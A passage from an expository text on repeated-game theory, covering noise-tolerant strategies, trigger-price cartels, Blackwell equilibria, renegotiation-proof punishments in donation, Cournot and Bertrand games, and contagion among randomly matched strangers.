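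These strategies are less useful for enforcing full cooperation when donating the maximum is not efficient. In this example, two generous players each donate the maximum, although both would get a higher payoff if they donated the efficient amount. Either player can therefore make both better off by switching to a different strategy. In the two-action prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mutual generosity is a Nash equilibrium. McAvoy and Hauert also show that no player can enforce a generous relationship based on the higher payoff, because that payoff is outside the range these strategies can control.

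### Reaction functions in duopoly

Economists had studied proportionate responses in duopolies since 1968, when Friedman proposed that each firm might set its action as a function of its rival's last one. In *Subgame perfect reaction function equilibria in discounted duopoly supergames are trivial* (1986), William Stanford resolved the open question of whether such reaction functions could be subgame perfect. He showed that in a general class of duopoly games with discounting, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in reaction functions is for both firms to play their Nash actions in every round, regardless of past play.

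In the Cournot duopoly, a firm's best output depends on what its rival will produce next, and the rival will base that on the firm's own last output. But a reaction function bases the firm's output on the rival's last output, which does not affect the firm's best choice. In an additive game, players can avoid this problem by making each other indifferent between all actions. The Cournot duopoly is not additive, so a response that makes a firm indifferent in one situation does not do so in another.

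Without discounting, reaction functions work much better. Stanford's companion paper, *On continuous reaction function equilibria in duopoly supergames with mean payoffs* (1986), proves that linear reaction functions can support collusion in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the Cournot example, both firms could produce 0.26 and answer each extra unit of the rival's output with about 0.85 of a unit. Any deviation then fades, so the average profit stays the same. At the efficient quantity of 1/4, the response would have to be one for one, so deviations would never fade. Firms can therefore get as close to the efficient outcome as they like, but can't reach it with symmetric linear responses.

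With discounting, one way to make responses to small deviations mild is to let the strategy depend on both players' last actions, as contrite versions of tit-for-tat do. In *An Extension of the "Folk Theorem" with Continuous Reaction Functions* (1991) and two later papers, Friedman and Samuelson use continuous strategies, in which a slight change in behaviour brings only a slight change in the response. According to Kamihigashi and Furusawa, Friedman and Samuelson's results show that the main idea of the folk theorem still holds when strategies must be continuous.

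## Allowing for mistakes and hidden actions

The strategies described so far are designed for players who always do what they intend and see exactly what the others did. But a farmer can misread a bill and pay too little, and a firm may see only the market price, not its rival's output. Players then have to decide how to respond to what looks like a low contribution, when it may have been an accident or may not have happened.

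### What a single mistake does

Suppose that in every round each of two players has a 1% chance of accidentally giving less than intended. Under grim trigger, the first slip ends cooperation for good, after about 50 rounds on average. The 2013 study *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that noise sooner or later turns a grim player into one who always defects. If the players instead punish each slip for only two rounds, they lose about one round in 26 to punishment.

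Matching players copy a mistake back and forth forever, as tit-for-tat players do. After one accidental moderation in the three-level donation game, each player averages 1.75 instead of 2. If the player due to cooperate next also moderates by mistake, both players moderate in every round and get 1.5. Neither gives more than the other just gave, so they give more again only if one of them does so by accident first. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that for reactive strategies that don't randomise, any error rate above zero removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation.

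### Generous matching

A generous player gives a little more than the other player gave. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a computer tournament with noise in which such strategies did well and tit-for-tat did rather poorly.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, tested generosity in a game where each player could give away 0 to 10 coins per round. A coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. Participants played with a computer program that either matched their last gift or gave one coin more. In the noisy conditions, the computer took two coins off a gift in every sixth round. The giver knew about the change but the receiver did not.

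Participants gave the matching program 7.6 coins on average without noise, but only 4.6 to 5.5 with it. They gave the generous program 6.8 coins without noise and 6.3 to 6.8 with it. Two matching programs playing each other would have done worse. If they had started at 10 coins and the errors had affected each in turn, they would have been down to 2 coins each after eight errors. Two generous programs would have recovered from each error within two rounds.

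If the partner adds one coin, a player who gives 9 coins gets 10 back, the same as a player who gives 10, so the player gains nothing by giving the last coin. Going one step up in the donation game has the same effect, because a player who always moderates then receives full cooperation. The limit that Lesigang and colleagues derive rules this out by requiring the benefit withheld to be at least the cost saved for every level.

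A designer can meet this limit by making the generosity proportional to the shortfall, as in the equilibria of Kamihigashi and Furusawa. In the coin game, a player could answer a gift that is x coins short with one that is 0.6x coins short. At δ = 0.9 this deters shortfalls of every size, since each missing coin saves the giver half a coin's worth now and loses them 0.54 of a coin's worth, after discounting, in the next round. Accidental shortfalls still shrink towards zero. Players who can give only whole coins would have to randomise between two gifts.

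This rule has the features that Wahl and Nowak's *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999) identifies in cooperative strategies that resist defectors when there are errors. Such strategies start with a high level of cooperation, give more than the partner gave, and cooperate fully only with a partner who does the same. A rule that adds a fixed coin does not meet the last condition. Wahl and Nowak also find that cooperation can emerge only if b(1 − p) > c, where b is the benefit, c the cost and p the error rate. This requirement is weak, since with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 it is met whenever errors affect fewer than two thirds of actions.

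According to *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, generosity is advantageous even without errors when players can choose any contribution level, because it raises contributions towards the efficient level.

### Contrite strategies

A contrite player accepts punishment for their own mistakes. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) describe the two-action version, contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Each player is in either good or bad standing. Defecting puts a player in bad standing, unless that player was in good standing and the other was not. A contrite player defects only when they are in good standing and the other player is not. After a mistaken defection, the offender therefore cooperates while the victim defects once, and then both return to cooperation.

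To use this idea with many levels, the players have to agree on what counts as an offence and how much the victim may withhold. In the three-level donation game, suppose giving less than the rule requires puts a player in bad standing. In the next round, the offender must cooperate fully while the victim defects. This punishment repeats until the offender cooperates and regains good standing. If both players give too little in the same round, both cooperate in the next.

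An offender saves at most 1 and loses a benefit of 3 a round later, so δ ≥ 1/3 is enough to deter the offence. The same condition makes the offender accept the punishment. The victim will carry it out, since defecting saves 1 and does not affect the victim's standing. The strategy is therefore subgame perfect whenever δ ≥ 1/3, and no strategy can sustain full cooperation in this game at a lower δ. Three-level matching is not subgame perfect at any δ, because its players, unlike contrite ones, do not take their own past actions into account and so cannot tell a punishment from a new offence.

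The victim could instead withhold only as much as the offender did. The players would then need a δ of 0.5, as under matching, but mistakes would lower their payoffs less. Ignoring discounting, an accidental moderation lowers the two players' combined payoff by 1 if the victim responds by moderating, and by 2.5 if the victim responds by defecting.

Contrition works only if the players agree on who is in good standing. Suppose Column wrongly believes that Row moderated. Column then withholds, believing this is justified, but Row sees an unprovoked offence and retaliates. Boerlijst and colleagues show that such a misperception starts the same kind of feud that occurs under tit-for-tat. With many levels, the players must also agree on how large each shortfall was. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* studies errors in carrying out a choice. It finds that generous tit-for-tat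 is highly effective against players who have not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat does even better against players who have.

Players don't need an explicit record of standing if they remember enough rounds. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched all deterministic strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that use the last three rounds. They wanted strategies that return to cooperation after an error but never let an opponent come out ahead in the long run. One they found, CAPRI, punishes a defection once, accepts one round of punishment for its own mistakes, and defects if play departs from a few recognised patterns of recovery.

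The search covered 2⁶⁴ strategies. With three actions there would be 3⁷²⁹, a number with 348 digits, so a designer can't repeat the search by brute force. The rules about accepting and limiting punishment are easier to extend to three actions, but someone still has to decide which patterns count as a recovery.

### Punishing a bad signal

Sometimes players never find out what the others did. A Cournot firm whose price falls from 1/2 to 3/8 can't tell whether its rival has overproduced or demand is weak. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show how a cartel can survive in such a market.

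The firms in their model agree on a low output and a trigger price. They keep to the agreement until the price falls below the trigger. Then they all produce their Nash quantities for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price, and return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a low price more likely. The firms keep to the agreement if the increased risk of a price war exactly offsets the extra profit from producing slightly more.

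Demand sometimes falls far enough to start a price war even though no firm has cheated. The firms know that nobody cheated, since each can work out that the others had no reason to. They punish anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. The price war is credible for the same reason as any Nash reversion.

In this model, repeated price wars help keep a cartel together, although economists had usually interpreted them as a sign that it was failing. Green and Porter suggest that the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s worked this way. Estimates from its weekly data imply roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks.

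Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, finds that under the best agreement in these conditions, firms generally produce more than the quantity that maximises joint profit. Near that quantity, a slightly higher output barely reduces joint profit but noticeably reduces the temptation to cheat, so the firms need fewer or shorter price wars. The best total output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes more variable or the number of firms grows.

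### The cost of false alarms

The donation game shows what this kind of punishment costs. Suppose the players can't see each other's actions, only a shared alarm. If both cooperate, it sounds in 5% of rounds. If one of them defects, it sounds 90% of the time. After an alarm, both defect for T rounds and then return to cooperation. Let δ = 0.9, and let V be the value of the whole stream of payoffs at the start of a cooperative round. Each player gets 2 now. With probability 0.95 the next round is cooperative too, and with probability 0.05 cooperation resumes only after T rounds worth nothing:

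V = 2 + δ[0.95V + 0.05δᵀV],

which gives

V = 2/[1 − δ + 0.05δ(1 − δᵀ)].

Multiplying V by 1 − δ gives the average payoff per round. For one round of punishment, V is 19.1 and the average is 1.91. For permanent punishment, V is 13.8 and the average is only 1.38, even though both players always do what they agreed to.

An alarm lowers each player's expected payoff by L = δ(1 − δᵀ)V, the value of the cooperation they miss. The average payoff is exactly 2 − 0.05L, so false alarms in effect reduce each player's payoff by 0.05L in every cooperative round. The prospect of losing L also deters deviations. A deviation that raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to q is not worthwhile if the cost it saves is at most (q − 0.05)L.

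| Rounds of punishment | Average payoff | Cost of an alarm, L | Detection rate needed to deter moderation | Detection rate needed to deter defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 34% | 63% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 3.15 | 21% | 37% |
| 5 | 1.69 | 6.22 | 13% | 21% |
| Permanent | 1.38 | 12.41 | 9% | 13% |

One round of punishment easily deters full defection, which the alarm detects 90% of the time. But a player who moderates saves 0.5, so one round deters moderation only if the alarm sounds at least 34% of the time when someone moderates. Players here have a new reason to make small deviations, which save less than large ones but are much harder to distinguish from bad luck.

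### How wide a tolerance band to allow

A signal is usually a number, such as a price, and the players choose the cutoff that triggers an alarm. Suppose the players in the donation game see the total benefit they have given each other, plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.025. Without the error, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one moderates and 3 if one defects. If totals below 4.31 trigger the alarm, it has the properties assumed above, a false alarm rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detecting defection. It detects moderation only 25% of the time, so one round of punishment is not enough.

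A player who moderates once under this rule gains 0.5 now and loses 0.35 through the higher risk of punishment. The other player loses 1.35. The excess tolerance therefore benefits the player who uses it at the other's expense, but only while the other keeps cooperating.

The players can fix this by tolerating less or by punishing for longer. A narrower band catches more moderators but also causes more false alarms. For each length of punishment, there is a widest band that still deters moderation:

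| Rounds of punishment | Widest tolerance | False alarms | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 13.1% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.1% | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 0.8% | 1.94 |
| Permanent | 2.92 | 0.2% | 1.96 |

Harsher punishments now give better results, which reverses the ranking in the previous table. A harsher punishment lets the players overlook slightly bad signals and react only to very bad ones, which are much better evidence of cheating. With a tolerance of 1.15, an alarm is 3.4 times as likely when one player moderates as when both cooperate, and this ratio rises to about 14 with a tolerance of 2.92.

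Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti reached a similar conclusion about cartels in 1986. In the best equilibrium, the firms only ever produce two quantities, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Pearce, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that mild punishments should be avoided because they must be triggered by a larger set of signals, which distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour.

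This advice is reliable only if the designer knows how often extreme errors occur. If errors large enough to cause a false alarm actually happened in 2% of rounds, the average payoff would fall to 1.69 with permanent punishment but only to 1.86 with five rounds of punishment. Real shocks, such as a failed harvest, may be far more common than a normal distribution predicts. A moderately long punishment with a fairly wide tolerance loses little if the estimates are right, and much less than permanent punishment if they are wrong.

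### Strategies that work for all patient players

Players may also be unsure of the discount factor. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for strategies that don't depend on its exact value. A Blackwell equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. David Blackwell introduced the idea for individual decisions in 1962.

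This requirement makes it hard to use randomisation. A player randomises willingly only between equally good actions. The argument that Kalai and colleagues used against reactive strategies implies that actions that are equally good at every δ in some interval must give the same expected payoff in each round, including the current one. In the donation game, cooperating always gives a lower payoff than defecting in the current round, so a generous strategy that randomises after a defection can't be part of a Blackwell equilibrium. The contrite strategy above qualifies because it never randomises and works at every δ from 1/3 upwards.

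When players see each other's actions, the requirement rules out few outcomes. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem similar to Fudenberg and Maskin's, and note that Nash reversion always meets the requirement. The main change is that some punishments have to be milder. Holding a player to the minmax payoff can require the punishers to randomise between actions that give them different payoffs in the current round, which is impossible in a Blackwell equilibrium. In one of their examples, the minmax payoff is 1/2, but the harshest punishment that meets the requirement leaves the player with 3/4, compared with 1 under Nash reversion.

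With a noisy public signal, the restriction is tighter. In almost all games, players without a shared lottery can randomise only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This can reduce their payoffs, because randomising sometimes makes cheating easier to detect.

Cavounidis and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which a bad signal appears 10% of the time if both players cooperate, 20% if one defects and 90% if both do. Patient players who never randomise can average at most 1 each. The donation game's payoffs lead to the same figure. A defection that gains 1 raises the chance of a bad signal by 10 percentage points, so the loss L that follows the signal must be at least 10 to deter it. The signal still appears 10% of the time when both players cooperate, which lowers the average payoff by at least 1 a round. Players who occasionally defect on purpose make the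 signal more informative and can average about 1.04, but only if they know the discount factor δ exactly.

The loss is this large because the signal doesn't reveal who defected, so the players can only punish both. If signals indicate who probably defected, the players can shift payoff from that player to the other instead of lowering both payoffs. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that very patient players can then get close to full cooperation in a Blackwell equilibrium, under some technical conditions.

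Price triggers can also meet the requirement. In the donation game with a 5% false alarm rate and a 25% chance of detecting moderation, two rounds of punishment sustain full cooperation at every δ above about 0.75.

Private signals are a much greater obstacle. Suppose each player gets their own noisy signal, and one player's error gives no information about the other's. After a bad signal, a player doesn't know whether the other has seen anything wrong, or whether the other expects to punish or be punished. Known ways of sustaining cooperation here depend on players being exactly indifferent between actions. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that with such signals, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only Blackwell outcome is the stage-game Nash equilibrium in every round. Their conditions also cover the three-level donation game, because in the current round defecting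 is always better than moderating, and moderating is always better than cooperating. A designer should therefore try to give the players a common record of what happened, even an inaccurate one, before relying on any punishment.

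## Making punishments survive renegotiation

Most of the punishments so far hurt the victim as well as the offender. Under grim trigger in the donation game, one defection cuts both players' payoffs from 2 to 0 in every later round. Neither player can gain by abandoning this punishment alone, so it is subgame perfect. But players who can talk to each other might agree to forget the defection and go back to cooperating, since both would rather have 2 than 0. A player who expects to be forgiven this way is no longer deterred from defecting.

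Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that such a threat is nearly self-contradictory. It works only if the players believe they can sustain cooperation before a deviation but not after it, even though they face the same game in both cases.

The two-round agreement described earlier has this weakness. Its players are supposed to choose C in the first round. In the second, they play an equilibrium worth 4 each if both chose C, and one worth 1 each otherwise. If they would renegotiate to the better equilibrium anyway, they have no incentive to choose C, and they each get 4 in the first round instead of 5. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, uses a similar game to point out the paradox that players who can always agree on the best outcome still available cannot achieve the best outcome overall.

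### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin define two tests that compare continuations, meaning the play a strategy prescribes after a given history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because cooperating is better for both players than the punishment. Stick-and-carrot punishments also fail because both players would rather skip the stick phase.

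The weak test compares an equilibrium's continuations only with one another. Defecting in every round passes because it has just one continuation. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent defection fails this test whenever a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium sustains cooperation. In some games, no equilibrium passes the strong test.

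### Repayment in the prisoner's dilemma

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, even if they can renegotiate, by using punishments that benefit the punisher. This disproved Farrell's 1983 conjecture that renegotiation would rule out all cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A review of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

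The solution is to use a punishment that benefits the victim. After a defection, the offender cooperates while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the offender doesn't cooperate in the punishment round, the players repeat it. The victim has no incentive to forgive the offender and skip the punishment, because defecting while the offender cooperates gives the victim a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

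The contrite strategy described earlier already makes offenders repay in this way, so it withstands renegotiation as well as mistakes. In the three-level donation game, the offender gets −1 in the repayment round and the victim gets 3, instead of 2 each. The strategy requires δ ≥ 1/3, the lowest threshold any strategy can reach in this game, so protecting against renegotiation doesn't require players to be more patient. Farrell and Maskin (1989) confirm in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, their reply to van Damme, that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is sustainable for the same range of δ with renegotiation as without it.

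With three levels, the players can also choose a smaller repayment, but it works less well. If the offender only moderates while the victim defects, the offender gets −0.5, which is 2.5 less than under cooperation. Defecting gains 1, so the threshold rises to 1/2.5 = 0.4. The victim gets exactly 2, the same as under cooperation, so the punishment just passes the weak test, which a punishment fails only if both players would strictly gain by dropping it. The smaller repayment also lowers the players' combined payoff in that round to 1.5, compared with 2 under full repayment and 4 under cooperation.

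The victim can't be lenient either. If the victim moderated while the offender cooperated, the victim would get 2.5 and the offender 1. But the offender could avoid this fine by defecting and get 2, as much as from mutual cooperation. An offender who defected in every repayment round would never be worse off for having cheated.

### The condition for any two-player game

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* extends van Damme's result to two-player games with any number of actions. Suppose the players agree on payoffs that give each of them more than the minmax payoff. If they are patient enough, they can sustain the agreement in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if, for each player as the offender, there is a pair of actions with two properties:

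1. Even if the offender makes the best reply to the punisher's action, the offender gets less than the agreed payoff.
2. If both carry out their part, the punisher gets at least the agreed payoff.

Lenient repayment has the second property but not the first. Mutual defection has the first but not the second.

The strategy built from these pairs starts with the agreement. After a deviation, the players use the offender's punishment pair for t rounds and then return to the agreement. If the offender deviates during the punishment, it starts again. If the punisher deviates, the offender is let off and the punisher's own punishment begins. The number of rounds has to satisfy

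t × (offender's payoff from the pair) + (offender's highest possible payoff) < (t + 1) × (agreed payoff).

The left-hand side is the most a player can get from one deviation and the punishment that follows, and the right-hand side is what the player gets by complying. In the donation game with full repayment, t = 1 is enough, since −1 + 3 is less than 2 × 2.

Offenders accept the punishment because its value to them rises as they work through it, and deviating would restart it. The punisher gets at least the agreed payoff throughout, and would lose by deviating and becoming the offender. The players also can't agree to cut the punishment short, because at every stage returning to the agreement sooner would help the offender but not the punisher.

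The two properties are also necessary, except that the offender's best reply may give exactly the agreed payoff instead of less. To see why, take a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium and find its worst continuation for player 1. If several are equally bad, take the one that is best for player 2.

- Player 2 must get at least the agreed payoff in this continuation, or both players would prefer the agreement.
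- Player 2 must get at least that much in its first round too. Otherwise the remaining rounds would be better for player 2 than the whole, and they could not also be better for player 1 without failing the test. They would then be just as bad for player 1 and better for player 2, which contradicts the choice of continuation.
- Player 1 can make the best reply in the first round, and nothing worse can follow than starting the same continuation again. The best reply can therefore give no more than the continuation is worth, which is at most the agreed payoff.

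The actions in that first round are the required pair. This half of the theorem holds at every δ. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) prove in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that it also holds for games with infinitely many actions.

The other half had a gap. Some agreed payoffs don't come from any single pair of actions, so the players have to vary what they do from round to round, without reaching a point where both would rather switch to another part of the sequence. Farrell and Maskin's method relied on a payoff that players may be unable to reach if they randomise independently. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gave a counterexample with two actions per player and offered a new proof. The published version by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) needs slightly stronger conditions. Kivinen and Kuzmics explain that at least one of the two punishers must get strictly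 more than the agreed payoff. The gap doesn't affect full cooperation in the donation game or the Cournot duopoly, where a single pair of actions gives the agreed payoffs.

### The strong test with three levels

Full repayment passes the strong test when players can only cooperate or defect, but fails it when they can also moderate. At δ = 0.9, full repayment followed by cooperation gives the offender an average of 1.7 a round and the victim 2.1. If instead the offender always cooperates, while the victim moderates with probability 1/4 in each round and otherwise cooperates, the offender averages 1.75 and the victim 2.125. Both would therefore rather switch to this arrangement than go through with the repayment, and they can sustain it in another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

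The players can pass the strong test by never returning to equal payoffs after a defection. In the next round, the offender cooperates while the victim defects. In every round after that, the offender cooperates while the victim moderates. At both stages, no feasible outcome would be better for both players. An offender who defects at either stage gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, so the punishment requires δ ≥ 1/2. It is a poor choice for players who make mistakes, because a single one permanently halves the offender's payoff.

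### Repayment in a Cournot duopoly

When two Cournot firms share the monopoly profit equally, each earns 1/8. Suppose an offender must produce nothing while the other firm produces y. The punisher earns y(1 − y), which is at least 1/8 if y is between about 0.146 and 0.854. The offender's best reply earns (1 − y)²/4, which is less than 1/8 if y is above about 0.293. Any y between 0.293 and 0.854 therefore satisfies Farrell and Maskin's condition.

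The condition guarantees success only if firms are patient enough, and how patient they must be depends on y. With one round of punishment, a firm that deviates at any stage earns nothing in the next round instead of 1/8. An offender who refuses to stay out gains (1 − y)²/4, and a punisher who produces the monopoly quantity instead of y gains (y − 1/2)². Both gains are 1/36 when y = 2/3. The threshold is then 2/9, or about 0.22, which is lower than for the best symmetric stick.

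| Punishment | Offender's profit | Other firm's profit | Lowest δ | Test passed by patient firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both produce 1/3 for ever | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.529 | neither |
| Both produce 5/12 once | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.281 | neither |
| Offender produces 0 and the other 2/3, once | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | weak |
| Offender produces 1/4 and the other 1/2, for ever | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.200 | weak |
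| Offender produces 0 and the other 1/2, once | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | weak and strong |

Farrell and Maskin show that patient Cournot firms can pass the strong test only if their total profit is as high during a punishment as under the agreement. This is why the punisher in the last row produces exactly the monopoly quantity.

Renegotiation rules out very unequal agreements. Suppose one firm is to get 10% of the monopoly profit, or 0.025. To hold the profit from that firm's best reply below 0.025, the other firm must produce more than 0.684 and so earn less than 0.217. But the punishing firm's agreed profit is 0.225, so it would rather forgive than punish. In general, each firm must get more than 1/9 of the monopoly profit, or more than 1/4 if punishments have to be efficient. Without renegotiation, patient firms can sustain any split that gives both a positive profit.

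### Games in which renegotiation rules out more

When firms compete on price and the punisher sets a fixed price, the offender can earn almost as much as the punisher by undercutting slightly. The agreement must therefore give firm 1 more than firm 2 so that firm 2 can punish firm 1, and give firm 2 more than firm 1 so that firm 1 can punish firm 2. It can't do both, so no agreement with positive profits survives renegotiation if firms punish with fixed prices. If the punisher randomises over prices, the offender can't be sure of undercutting. Patient firms can then share the monopoly profit, as long as each gets more than about 32% of it.

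The result for fixed prices also depends on firms being able to cut prices by arbitrarily small amounts. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) finds that weak renegotiation-proofness rules out no relevant outcome if prices come in discrete steps. Suppose demand is 1 minus the price, production costs nothing and firms set prices in hundredths. If they split the market equally at the monopoly price, each earns 0.125. A punisher who charges 0.15 while the offender charges more earns 0.1275, but an offender who undercuts to 0.14 earns only 0.1204. The condition holds, but by so little that two rounds of this punishment work only if δ is at least about 0.98, compared with about 0.5 for permanent price competition.

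Farrell and Maskin's advertising game has three actions. A firm that advertises "high" creates demand for its product, and a firm that advertises "dirty" can turn its rival's high profile against it. The game is symmetric, and the row firm's payoffs are:

| | Rival high | Rival low | Rival dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The highest total payoff is 3, and the firms can divide it by taking turns to advertise high while the other advertises low. They can punish an offender by having it advertise high while the other firm plays dirty. The punisher gets 2, so this punishment supports any agreement that gives each firm less than 2 on average. No weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives a firm an average of more than 2. A firm can get more than 2 in a round only by advertising high against low, and an offender who is supposed to choose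 low could switch to dirty and get 2. Without renegotiation, a firm could average almost 3.

In one of Farrell and Maskin's games, a version of stone-scissors-paper, no cooperative agreement survives renegotiation. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Players who took turns winning would average 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium. But a punisher's chance of winning is at most the probability of their most likely action. The offender can win with that probability by playing the action that beats it, so the offender's best reply always earns at least as much as the punisher does. As in price competition, each player would need a higher agreed payoff than the other, but here randomising doesn't help. Such games are exceptional. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every finite two-player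 game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium for δ close enough to 1.

A particular player may not want that equilibrium. Kivinen and Kuzmics study an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with somewhat different interests. The decision-maker could get full honesty by threatening to ignore all future advice after a lie, but both players would want to renegotiate that threat. In the efficient equilibria that survive renegotiation, the expert can still be honest, but the decision-maker has to compromise instead of using the information purely for their own benefit.

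### More than two players

In the four-player public goods game, one offender can't repay three victims. If the offender contributes 10 units and the others contribute nothing, each of the others gets 15, less than the 20 they get under cooperation. No other combination of contributions works either, because the three can get the total of 60 they get under cooperation only if all four players contribute everything.

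The group can still technically pass the weak test, which requires only that at least one player would not gain by forgiving. For one round, the offender and one innocent player contribute everything while the other two keep everything. Those two get 20 each, so they have no reason to forgive, and the threat works if δ ≥ 1/2. But the innocent contributor gets only 10. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their tests are right for more than two players, because smaller groups could make their own deals.

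Compensation would be easier if players could pay each other. Baliga and Evans (2000) study repeated games with such side payments. If the players are patient and have enough money, strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria exist. As δ approaches 1, their payoffs cover all efficient outcomes that give every player at least the minmax payoff.

### Could players hold to the original threat?

Players who can agree to cancel a punishment might also be able to agree in advance not to. If both understand that cancelling it would make cheating profitable, they could ignore any later offer to do so.

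Farrell and Maskin reply that players who believe they can sustain cooperation won't give it up just because one of them cheated once, even if they had agreed to. They present their test as a middle position on how much past play can affect later play. No threat would work if it had no effect, and subgame perfection would be pointless if it could make individuals act against their own interests. In their view, past play can determine which of two continuations the players follow when each prefers a different one, but it can't make them carry out a plan that both would rather drop.

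This reply assumes that the old agreement loses all force once the players renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that other theorists assume otherwise. In a 1988 paper by DeMarzo, any player can insist on returning to the original agreement at any time. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain any payoffs above the minmax level. Pearce, in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, argues that what players find credible has to depend on the history of play, since cooperation in a repeated game relies on that history making a difference.

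Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, make negotiation part of the game. After each round, one player may propose a new plan, and the other accepts or rejects it. The players' norm covers their responses to proposals as well as to actions. If Bob proposes to end a punishment, the norm can have Ann reject the offer and reward her for doing so with a continuation she likes best and Bob likes least. The punishment then stands, although both would prefer to end it. In games with a lot of conflict, such as the prisoner's dilemma, every payoff above the minmax level survives this kind of renegotiation. Where the players' interests mostly coincide, many inefficient outcomes don't survive, because there may be no continuation that rewards one player at the other's expense.

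Safronov and Strulovici also question Farrell and Maskin's assumption, used for the randomised punishments, that players can observe the probabilities with which others randomise. If players see only the resulting actions, far fewer equilibria can pass the weak test. In one example, the only one left is to play an inefficient Nash equilibrium in every round.

A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute for the donation game or the Cournot duopoly, because repayment requires no more patience than grim trigger and doesn't rely on the players refusing to forgive. The choice matters in price competition, where firms that don't randomise or make side payments need either very high patience and coarse price steps, or a norm strong enough to stop them from forgiving a deviation even when both would prefer to.

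## Enforcing cooperation among strangers

An offender can make amends to a victim only if the two meet again and recognise each other, and in a large market they may do neither. Game theorists usually model such a market by random matching, in which players form random pairs every round and each pair plays the stage game once. Players see only what happens in their own matches and don't know who their partner is or what that partner did before, so nobody can single out a cheater later.

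### Contagion

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) show that players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation by punishing everybody. Each player cooperates until a defection occurs in one of their own matches, and from then on defects against everyone they meet. Their partners then start defecting too, and defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it, a process economists call contagion.

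The punishment is slow, so the first defector can keep exploiting players whom the infection has not reached. Suppose four players are rematched in every round to play the donation game. The first defector gets 3 and infects one partner. In the next round, the two infected players meet each other with probability 1/3. Otherwise, they meet and infect the other two players, and nobody cooperates again. Defecting is therefore worth 3 + 6δ/(3 − δ), compared with 2/(1 − δ) for cooperating, so contagion deters the first defection if δ is at least 0.535. For two fixed partners using grim trigger, δ only has to be at least 1/3.

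| Players | Lowest δ that deters the first defection | Highest δ at which the first victim would punish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.535 | no limit |
| 6 | 0.610 | no limit |
| 8 | 0.653 | 0.98 |

The figures are the same in the three-level donation game if players treat moderation as defection, because moderating would save a player less than defecting and spread the infection just as fast.

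The patience required rises slowly with the size of the population. Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) explains that the number of infected players grows exponentially at first, so the time needed to reach most of the population grows only with the logarithm of its size.

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, work out an example with 12 players and a δ of 0.9. If the players are randomly rematched in pairs, contagion deters the first defection as long as the cost of cooperating is at most 70% of the benefit it gives. For fixed partners, the limit is 90%. Rematching the players in larger groups raises the limit, because a defection then spreads to several players at once. The limit is 85% of the group's total benefit in groups of six, and 90% if all 12 play together.

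### Will the first victim punish?

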